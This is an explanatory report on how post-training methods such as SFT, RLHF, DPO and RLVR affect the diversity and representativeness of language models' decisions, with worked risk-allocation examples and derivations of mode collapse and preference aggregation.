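# Does post-training narrow the range of decision styles a language model can represent?

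## What it means for a model to represent a decision style

Post-training, the stage of training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant, makes a language model's answers more useful and usually more alike. That sameness does no harm when a question has one right answer, but the answers to other questions depend on how a person weighs risk, loyalty or fairness, which varies from person to person. A decision style is a stable way of turning a situation into a choice, such as a risk attitude, a ranking of family over self, or a habit in strategic games. Whether post-training shrinks the range of decision styles a model can represent depends a good deal on what "represent" means.

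Suppose three people have the same amount of savings, and each can put any share of it into a risky fund. A cautious investor puts in 10%, a balanced investor 50% and a bold investor 90%. None of them has made a mistake. What would it take for one model to represent all three?

A style has to be stable, so giving three different answers is not quite enough. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and manner that persist across one speaker's documents. This definition allows different behaviour in different situations, so long as "persona and situation together predict behavior", and the same holds for a decision style. Suppose a second question asks how much insurance to buy. On either question alone, a model that picks a style at random each time gives the same mix of answers as the three people. But the cautious investor is cautious both times, so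 one person in three gives the cautious answer to both questions, while the model does so only one time in nine.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model offered the three allocations might assign a probability of 0.2 to 10%, 0.7 to 50% and 0.1 to 90%. If the software samples according to these probabilities, a thousand fresh conversations would produce 10% about 200 times, 50% about 700 times and 90% about 100 times. If it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, all thousand would produce 50%. What a user sees therefore depends on both the probabilities, which training changes, and the sampling method.

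A base model has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with a list of similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Its training objective rewards it for giving each continuation a probability in proportion to how often it occurs (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*). If half the people who write about such a choice would take the 10% option, the best prediction gives that option a probability of 0.5. These people are the writers of the training text, not the general public. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the same ability as playing many characters by predicting what each might say, and describes post-training as making one of them, the Assistant, the default.

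Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same prediction objective but trains the model on questions paired with chosen answers, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. According to Lambert, the early recipe for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, used about ten thousand examples, and the recipe for Tülu 3, a 2024 open model, used about a million. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when the data contain only one answer to a question, the loss is lowest if the model gives that answer a probability of one. If the data showed all three allocations in separate replies, the model would learn to spread its probability across them. How far SFT narrows a model therefore depends partly on its examples.

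Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole replies. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, to those comparisons. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time. The language model then trains to maximise

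expected r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The KL weight λ sets the price of moving: the smaller it is, the more a slight difference in reward counts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It takes a pair of replies, one that people chose (y_c) and one that they rejected (y_r), and lowers the loss

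−log σ( λ log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − λ log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). In words, training raises the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and it counts each reply's change from the starting model rather than its raw probability. If raters chose the 50% allocation over the 90% one, DPO widens the gap between them.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's answer is right, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours whatever led to the correct ones. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, because all its attempts score the same. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty at this stage. No program can check an answer to the investors'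 question, so RLVR does not train on it directly. Any effect on risk attitude would have to come indirectly from training on mathematics and code.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open case, with checkpoints and data released from every stage. Its Think models go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while its RL-Zero models apply RLVR directly to the base model, so researchers can study the stages separately. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The later part of base training included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Comparisons of a modern base model with its post-trained version therefore start from a text predictor that has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

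### Three meanings of "represent"

In its plainest sense, "represent" refers to a model's default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt names no perspective. The model represents the three investors in this sense if all three allocations appear across repeated runs.

Steerability is how faithfully a model adopts the perspective a prompt asks for. The request may be an instruction ("answer as someone who cannot afford to lose this money") or a set of examples, such as an investor's past choices. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the more familiar use of examples to bring out a skill the model already has. Translating a sentence draws on existing knowledge, whereas predicting a particular stranger's next investment requires the model to override its prior expectations with new evidence. A model can be good at one and poor at the other.

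Distributional match means that a model gives each answer about as often as a named population would. If 60% of the population would choose "10%", 30% would choose "50%" and 10% would choose "90%", the model should give those answers about 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If nearly everyone in the population would choose the same answer, a model that nearly always gives that answer is a good match, even though its answers vary little.

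A model can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The table takes a population that splits equally among the three allocations.

| The model's behaviour | Varied by default | Steerable | Matches the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% unless the prompt names a style, then follows it | No | Yes | No |
| Draws the three allocations equally often, whatever the prompt asks | Yes | No | Yes |
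| Answers 10% in eight runs of ten and the others once each, but follows any named style | Yes | Yes | No |

Dierking and colleagues explicitly distinguish a model's defaults from its steerability. They use "default collapse" for ordinary answers that concentrate on one perspective and "steerability loss" for instructions that stop working, and either can occur without the other. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default like this does little harm if users can override it, but it does more when they don't know they need to.

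The *Roadmap* of Sorensen and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. Steerable and distributional pluralism correspond to steerability and distributional match. The third, Overton pluralism, has no exact counterpart among the three meanings above. It is named after the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable, and it requires a model to present all the reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one reply. A reply that makes the case for 10%, for 50% and for 90% is Overton-pluralistic even if the model writes the same reply every time. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 covered both sides of a controversial question more often than the base model, but varied less from one sample to the next. That may well be an improvement for a reader who wants advice, but an agent that has to place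 the order must still choose one number.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets to show how three tests differ. An Overton test checks whether the reply covers the defensible positions. A steerability test checks whether the reply puts access for people with limited mobility first when the model is instructed to do so. A distributional test compares how often the model gives each answer with how residents split, say 50/30/20.

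A model may accurately estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, yet not choose the options at those rates itself. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared models' estimates with their own choices on the World Values Survey and found that the most likely answer differed on 37% of questions, averaged over three models. In the rest of this report, distributional match refers to the answers a model gives when asked to choose, since those are what its users receive.

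### Measuring spread and match

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. With p_i as the probability of option i,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely, which for three options gives 1.58 bits. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions P and Q lie:

TV = ½ Σ |P_i − Q_i|.

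Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

If a population splits 50/30/20 across three answers and a model splits 90/8/2, the gaps are 0.40, 0.22 and 0.18, and half their sum is a distance of 0.40. The model puts 40 percentage points too much probability on the most popular answer and too little on the other two. Its entropy is 0.54 bits, compared with 1.49 for the population. Both have the same most common answer, so a test that scored only that answer would give the model full marks.

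Neither entropy nor distance is sufficient alone. Entropy ignores which answer is which. A model that answers 20/30/50 has the same entropy as the 50/30/20 population above, although it has swapped the most and least popular options and is 0.30 away. Distance can be small even when a model drops an answer entirely, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with a group that answers 70/20/10. A model that answers 70/30/0 is only 0.10 away, but it never gives the third answer, which one person in ten gives.

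Averaging over people can hide still larger errors. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and the model reverses these rates. The overall split is 50/50 for both the people and the model, so the distance between them is zero, even though it is 0.60 within each group.

The same arithmetic applies to steering, where a large change in a model's answers is easy to mistake for an accurate one. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the model's distance from a group's real answers before and after the prompt names the group. Suppose workers under thirty would choose the three allocations in the proportions 30/50/20, and the model's default is 20/60/20, a distance of 0.10. Told to answer as a young worker, the model switches to 0/10/90. This is a caricature of young workers, and the distance has risen to 0.70.

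### Minority and extreme answers, shift and spread

A minority answer is one that few people give, while an extreme answer lies at the end of a scale, however many people give it. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide. If a population splits 4/92/4 over the three allocations, the answers at the ends are both rare and extreme. If it splits 48/4/48, the answers at the ends are still extreme, but the balanced allocation is the minority answer.

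If training removes every answer that fewer than 5% of people give, the 4/92/4 population loses both its cautious and its bold investors, and every remaining answer is 50%. The 48/4/48 population loses its moderates and becomes 50/0/50. Its entropy also falls, from 1.20 bits to 1.00, but its standard deviation, which accounts for distance along the scale, rises slightly from 39 percentage points to 40. So a model can lose a minority view and become more polarised. For answers on an ordered scale, both entropy and standard deviation are worth reporting.

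A change in the average is different from narrowing. The three investors put in 10%, 50% and 90%, an average of 50% with a standard deviation of about 33 points. If training moved them to 0%, 40% and 80%, the average would fall by ten points and the spread would stay the same, which would be a shift towards caution. If it moved them to 45%, 50% and 55%, the average would stay the same but the standard deviation would drop to about 4 points. This would be narrowing, but a study that compared only averages would find no effect. In the *Roadmap*, Sorensen and colleagues make the related criticism that researchers who ask which group a model most resembles often compare average responses instead of whole distributions.

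Near either end of a scale, the average answer limits how much the answers can vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 when answers average 50, but at most 14 when they average 98, with 98% of them at 100 and the rest at 0. A strong enough push towards boldness or caution therefore also reduces the spread, even if nothing in the training acted directly against variety.

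## Why optimising a reward concentrates a model's answers

Although the reward does not penalise variety, the model that does best on RLHF's objective often gives nearly all the probability to one answer. A few lines of algebra show how large this effect is.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sums run over all possible replies y and the logarithm is natural. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. If λ were zero, the best model would give only the highest-scoring reply. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows that the penalty amounts to two extra rewards. One goes to replies that were likely under the starting model, which keeps the text fluent. The other goes to replies that are unlikely under the model in training,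 which favours variety.

The best compromise multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

To check that nothing does better, solve this for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + λ log Z, and put that back into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

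λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the maximum is at π*.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/λ).

A gap in reward between two answers multiplies their odds by exp(gap/λ). Suppose a model starts out equally likely to recommend the 10% and the 50% allocation, and the reward for the 50% answer is 0.5 higher. With λ = 1, the odds become 1.6 to 1, and the 50% answer gets 62% of the probability. With λ = 0.1, the odds become about 148 to 1, the 50% answer gets 99.3%, and the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.06. Yet in a reward model fitted to comparisons, a gap of 0.5 means that the higher-scoring answer is preferred only 62% of the time. The effect depends on the gap relative to λ, so doubling every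 reward is equivalent to halving λ. This makes values of λ hard to compare between reward models with different scales.

A reward can also favour an answer that was rare to begin with. For example, the earlier model split 20/70/10 over the three allocations, and a reward could score two of them equally and the 90% answer 0.3 higher.

| | Answers 10% | Answers 50% | Answers 90% | Average allocation | Entropy (bits) |
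|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 70% | 10% | 46% | 1.16 |
| Optimum at λ = 0.2 | 15% | 52% | 33% | 57% | 1.43 |
| Optimum at λ = 0.1 | 7% | 24% | 69% | 75% | 1.13 |
| Optimum at λ = 0.05 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 97.8% | 89% | 0.17 |

At λ = 0.2 the answers vary more than before training, because the reward has made a rare answer more common. At λ = 0.1 the average has risen by 29 points but entropy has barely changed, so the answers have become bolder without becoming much less varied. Entropy falls steeply only at λ = 0.05. A researcher who compared entropy before and after training could therefore find a rise, little change or a steep fall with the same reward, depending on λ.

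The 10% and 50% answers keep a ratio of 2 to 7 in every row. Any two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio, whatever the value of λ, because their rewards differ by 0 and exp(0) is 1. In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong one 0, so the optimum makes wrong answers less likely and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. If one correct method starts out 15 times as common as another, it is still 15 times as common at the optimum.

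### Is the direction of the KL divergence to blame?

The KL divergence is not symmetric. RLHF's penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as the reverse KL, and swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL. In the textbook account, which Lambert sets out, a model that minimises the forward KL to some target spreads over all the target's peaks, because the forward KL penalises it for missing any of them. This is called mode covering. A model that minimises the reverse KL can concentrate on one peak and miss the rest, which is called mode seeking. Since the usual penalty is a reverse KL, it is natural to suspect it when a model's answers become less varied. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), for instance, describe the reverse KL in RLVR as mode-seeking and consider other divergences as a remedy.

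GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reject this explanation. They point out that the textbook picture comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, and both divergences then reach zero at the same distribution. The penalty also measures distance to the starting model, whereas training moves the model towards π*, as the algebra above shows. If π* is concentrated, a model that matches it perfectly will be concentrated too.

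In their account, the shape of π* depends mainly on the rewards, the starting probabilities and λ. A small λ with unequal rewards is enough to produce a single dominant answer. At λ = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³. Under the same formula, no answer's probability reaches exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a guarantee against collapse, but an answer with odds of one in 10⁴³ will never turn up in practice.

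When the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, λ determines which is more likely after optimisation. They are equally likely when λ equals the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. In the table, which of the 50% and 90% answers is more likely switches at λ = 0.3/log 7, or about 0.15.

GX-Chen and colleagues also count equal rewards with very unequal starting probabilities as a cause of collapse. They call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Suppose a model splits 60/30/10 over three allocations and keeps that split because the rewards tie. By their standard, it fails to cover the rarest answer, but if the population also splits 60/30/10, the model matches it exactly. When rewards tie, the model keeps its starting mix of decision styles, whether or not that mix matches people's.

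Turning the penalty around does not remove the problem. With a forward KL penalty the optimum is

λ π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with two equally likely answers and a gap of 0.5, this gives the better answer 91% at λ = 0.1 and 99% at λ = 0.01. The direction does make some difference, though. Under the forward penalty, the worse answer's probability eventually falls in proportion to λ, so at λ = 0.001 it still appears about once in a thousand replies. Under the reverse penalty, it is gone for all practical purposes.

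There is also evidence that the direction of the KL can affect how quickly variety falls during training, although GX-Chen and colleagues are right that it does not determine where training ends up. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that minimising the reverse KL can move probability onto a subset of the target's likely answers within a few gradient steps, even if the model could represent the whole target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for training a small model on mathematics, and suggests that this was because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

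### Collapse during learning

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments is hard to explain by the optimum alone. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally. At the optimum, the two numbers keep their starting ratio. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of λ and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one number. It was usually 1, which the starting model already favoured, but not always. If the model had simply moved to the optimum, no run could have ended with only the less likely number.

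Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the learning process itself. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed list of answers. Each answer i has an adjustable score z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, each score changes at the rate

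p_i · (r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the model's current average reward. The factor p_i is there because an answer contributes to learning only when the model gives it. It follows that the logarithm of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄).

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the reward for each correct answer is 0.2 above average. But the score of the more common correct answer rises at a rate of 0.12, and the score of the rarer one at 0.04. If we follow these equations until the wrong answer's probability falls to 1%, the correct answers end up at about 90% and 9%. The ratio between them has grown from 3:1 to about 10:1, although they earned the same reward throughout. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 3:1.

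Sinha and colleagues' formula doesn't quite support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximises expected reward, and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only soften it. If every answer earns the same reward, no answer's reward is above average and the odds do not change, however unequal they are. In the worked example, the drift slows as the wrong answer disappears. The theorem also has no KL term. Adding one changes the objective to the one with optimum π*, so the penalty pulls answers with equal rewards back towards their starting ratio.

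That pull is weak when λ is small, and many recipes for reasoning models leave out the penalty. The argument is strongest without the penalty, because every split between equally good answers is then optimal, and which one the model reaches depends only on the path of learning.

Their simplest experiment uses a grid with two exits that carry the same reward. There are 35 paths to exit A and seven to exit B. They trained an agent with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt against others from the same group, and added an entropy bonus. The agent found both exits early in training, but by the end nearly every attempt finished at A. Similarly, a model could come to favour a decision it can reach through many lines of reasoning over one it can reach through only a few.

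They also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model, on reasoning problems with a known set of valid answers. With ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty, the model found 16% of the valid answers to causal puzzles, compared with 44% when they divided each reward by how often its answer occurred. This supports the idea that training makes common answers more common because they are already common. But they do not give the model's score before training, so we can't tell from the 16% how many answers the training removed.

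### Why supervised fine-tuning narrows too

SFT does not maximise a reward, but it also pushes an answer's probability towards one when the data contain only that answer to a prompt. The loss for a target answer y_t is −log π(y_t), which is 0.36 at a probability of 70%, 0.01 at 99%, and zero only at 100%.

If the data contain several answers in proportions p, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) log π(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π),

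with the entropy H(p) measured in natural logarithms. Training cannot change H(p), so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the data. Note that this is a forward KL, the supposedly mode-covering kind. It still drives the model to a single answer if the data contain only one, because there is nothing else to cover.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested what happens when the data do vary. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question coincide, and divided the model's figure by the human one. If people split 50/30/20 and the model splits 90/8/2, the chances are 38% and 82%, a ratio of 2.1. They compared four instruction-trained models with respondents to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning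 on enough of the respondents' answers, all four were close to 1. On a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the models started on both sides of the human level and moved towards it. So imitating data with a single approved answer per prompt is what makes a model narrower than people are, rather than imitation as such.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

When several answers are equally good, the optimum should leave their proportions alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings break such ties in favour of whatever is most typical. They draw on psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

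r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α says how much raters reward text for being likely under the base model. The noise does not depend on the answer, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/λ) · exp(r_true(y)/λ).

When α is above zero, the exponent is greater than one, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If α equals λ, the exponent is 2, and three equally useful answers that started with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%.

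The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and finds that the reply with the higher average log-probability per token usually got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two large base models supplied the probabilities. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it.

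These values of α should not be put directly into the exponent, because the regression used the average per token, while π_ref in the formula is the probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole reply, so at λ = 0.1 the exponent is about 1.06 instead of 6.7. It is safer to work from the odds. An odds factor of 1.42 corresponds to 0.35 points of reward, which at λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds between two replies by about 33. A mild preference for familiar text could therefore still have a large effect after strong optimisation.

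It is less certain that this reflects a taste for familiarity, because two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. In a further check in the same paper, using five base models and four preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This check did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets the ratings came from GPT-4, not people. None of this tests decision styles directly, and a rater who likes familiar phrasing may have no preference between a cautious investment and a bold one.

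### From the optimum to a trained model

All the formulas for π* describe where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop well before that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations with a learned reward, then sampled ten replies to each of a set of open-ended prompts. Under GRPO, the training reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. The average difference in meaning between replies fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the number of distinct ideas among the ten barely changed (4.01 before, 3.96 after), and the variety of wording increased. The replies narrowed somewhat, but far less than odds of 10⁴³ to one would imply.

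The formulas also treat each prompt separately, so they predict that a prompt left out of training keeps its starting probabilities. But a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on some can change its answers to others. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding or demonstrating the same side of a cultural value, such as individual autonomy over group loyalty. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect was about as strong for questions on work and family, topics left out of training, and it also appeared when the models answered in their own words. Narrowing can therefore be milder than the formula predicts on training prompts and still spread to prompts where it predicts no change.

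A model can concentrate its default answers and still be steerable. "How much should I invest?" and "How much should I invest, given that I enjoy taking risks?" are different prompts, each with its own starting probabilities and rewards. If raters reward replies that respect the user's wishes, the optimum can put nearly all the probability on 50% for the first question and on 90% for the second. The model would lose the bold answer to the second question only if training on the first also changed how it answers the second.

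## How pooled preference data favours the majority

When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, RLHF still gives each answer a single reward. The link between rewards and raters' choices is the logistic formula from the first section, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Developers choose the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. With only two answers, these scores reproduce the raters' split exactly. If 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer B, the gap is

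r_A − r_B = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

Since the RLHF optimum multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/λ), a model that starts out giving A and B equally often ends up with odds of

π*(A)/π*(B) = (0.55/0.45)^(1/λ).

At λ = 1, A gets 55% of the probability, the same as its share of the raters. At λ = 0.1 it gets about 88%, and at λ = 0.05 about 98%. If only 51% of raters preferred A, it would still get about 98% at λ = 0.01.

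Whether this is a problem depends on where the 55% comes from. If every rater would pick A 55 times out of 100, then everyone slightly prefers A, and a model that nearly always gives A suits them all. But if 55% of raters would always pick A and 45% would always pick B, the same model fails almost half of them. When each rater makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

### Preference collapse

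Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where a trained model almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. They attribute this more to the starting model than to λ. Even at λ = 1, the optimum multiplies the raters' odds by the starting model's odds. If the starting model gives A 1% of the time and B 99%, a 55% majority for A leaves A with only 1.2%, so the majority's preference nearly disappears. Lowering λ to 0.03 raises A to 89%. The stronger the regularisation, the more the result follows the starting model's preferences rather than those of the raters' majority.

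Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real starting models are by sampling pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies a reply's probability by another number below one. This result is better evidence about wording than about decisions. Thousands of differently worded replies can recommend the same 10% allocation, so the probabilities of different allocations, each summed over all the replies that recommend it, may be far less lopsided than the probabilities of two individual replies.

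Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unlikely replies. The model maximises the expected value of r(y) − log π(y), and the best solution is

π*(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′),

where the sum runs over all possible replies y′. With a gap of 0.20, A gets 55%, whatever the starting model did. The bonus must have a weight of exactly one, because only then does the optimum turn reward gaps into odds in the same way as the Bradley–Terry model.

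Including the starting model in the objective also kept the text fluent. Dropping it raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to replies that the starting model finds reasonably likely, and keep the usual penalty for the rest. This version brought the trained models' preferences closer to those of their reward models. The average divergence between the two, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama-2-7B was still far from matching its reward model, since a model that always gave the more popular answer to a 55/45 question would score only 0.60. Its replies also became more than twice as long and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which suggests that a closer match to raters' preferences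 need not make the text more varied.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A rater's age, income or mood can affect which reply they prefer, but the reward model usually receives only the prompt and the replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that, if every pair of replies is equally likely to come up, the fitted rewards rank replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

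An answer can win under this rule without being many people's first choice. Suppose 40% of investors are cautious, 25% balanced and 35% bold. The cautious and bold investors both have the 50% allocation as their second choice, and the balanced investors split evenly over theirs. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their comparisons and optimising from an even start gives the following:

| Allocation | First choice of | Average share of comparisons won | Probability at λ = 0.1 |
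|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 46.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 25% | 62.5% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 35% | 41.3% | 0.3% |

Pooled comparisons favour the answer that wins most often. With two answers, that is the majority's choice, but with three or more it can be a compromise that only the smallest group prefers and everyone else finds tolerable. The model then gives that answer nearly every time, and the answers at the ends of the scale disappear.

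Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see something else. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and minus one point to the other 80%. Including it benefits users by 1.2 points on average. But if people always pick what they value more, 80% of comparisons go against it. The reward gap is then ln 4, or about 1.39, and at λ = 0.1 the odds against mentioning the grant are about a million to one. These odds would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 points to the low-income users.

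Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns one deterministic reward from pooled comparisons will, for some populations, rank answers differently from their average value. The ranking usually does match average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The researchers also point out that weighting strong feelings more heavily is risky, because it can give control to the people with the most extreme preferences.

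They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number, which at least shows where people disagree. In a dataset where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the replies explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the two halves were analysed separately, but only 53% when they were pooled. Penalising answers with a wide spread of scores reduced the reward model's preference for harmful replies to adversarial prompts. For the investors, however, the same penalty would probably favour the 50% allocation again, since nobody strongly dislikes it.

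### What the average user loses

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. Someone who is nearly indifferent chooses almost at random, while someone with a strong preference rarely wavers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much of this information survives pooling. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers A to B with probability

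1/(1 + e^−β(u_A − u_B)).

Here β measures how consistently people choose and is unrelated to the KL weight λ. A method's distortion is the best average utility a model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

The loss can be large even with unlimited data. Suppose a fifth of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while everyone else values B at 0.1 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. Yet with β = 5, A wins 50.07% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. Gölz and colleagues build a case with many answers, only one of which has this hidden value, so that a method can find it only by luck. When each person makes a single comparison, they show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

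(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It works without a reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average. RLHF does worse: without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about β when β is large. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially with β.

The exponential case is rather special. Raters mostly compare answer a or answer b with a third answer, c, which is popular but which the starting model almost never gives. The constraint keeps c rare, so the choice is between a and b. Nearly everyone mildly prefers a to b, but a few raters love b, and their votes make b beat c slightly more often than a does. So b gets a higher reward than a, and RLHF favours it.

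*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al., 2026) traces this failure to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those that the starting model gives. If the two distributions match, RLHF with a limit on reward size comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. If they differ, some loss is unavoidable, but the paper's lay summary describes it as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's replies have at least some mismatch.

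This is a good defence of RLHF as a way of serving the average user, but it does not make RLHF representative. If 55% of people prefer A, 45% prefer B and all of them care equally, always answering A gives the highest average utility of any single policy. That policy has no distortion, but 45% of people never get the answer they want.

### Whose ratings prevail

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who rates a chatbot's replies. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, and collected 27,375 ratings. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants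 did.

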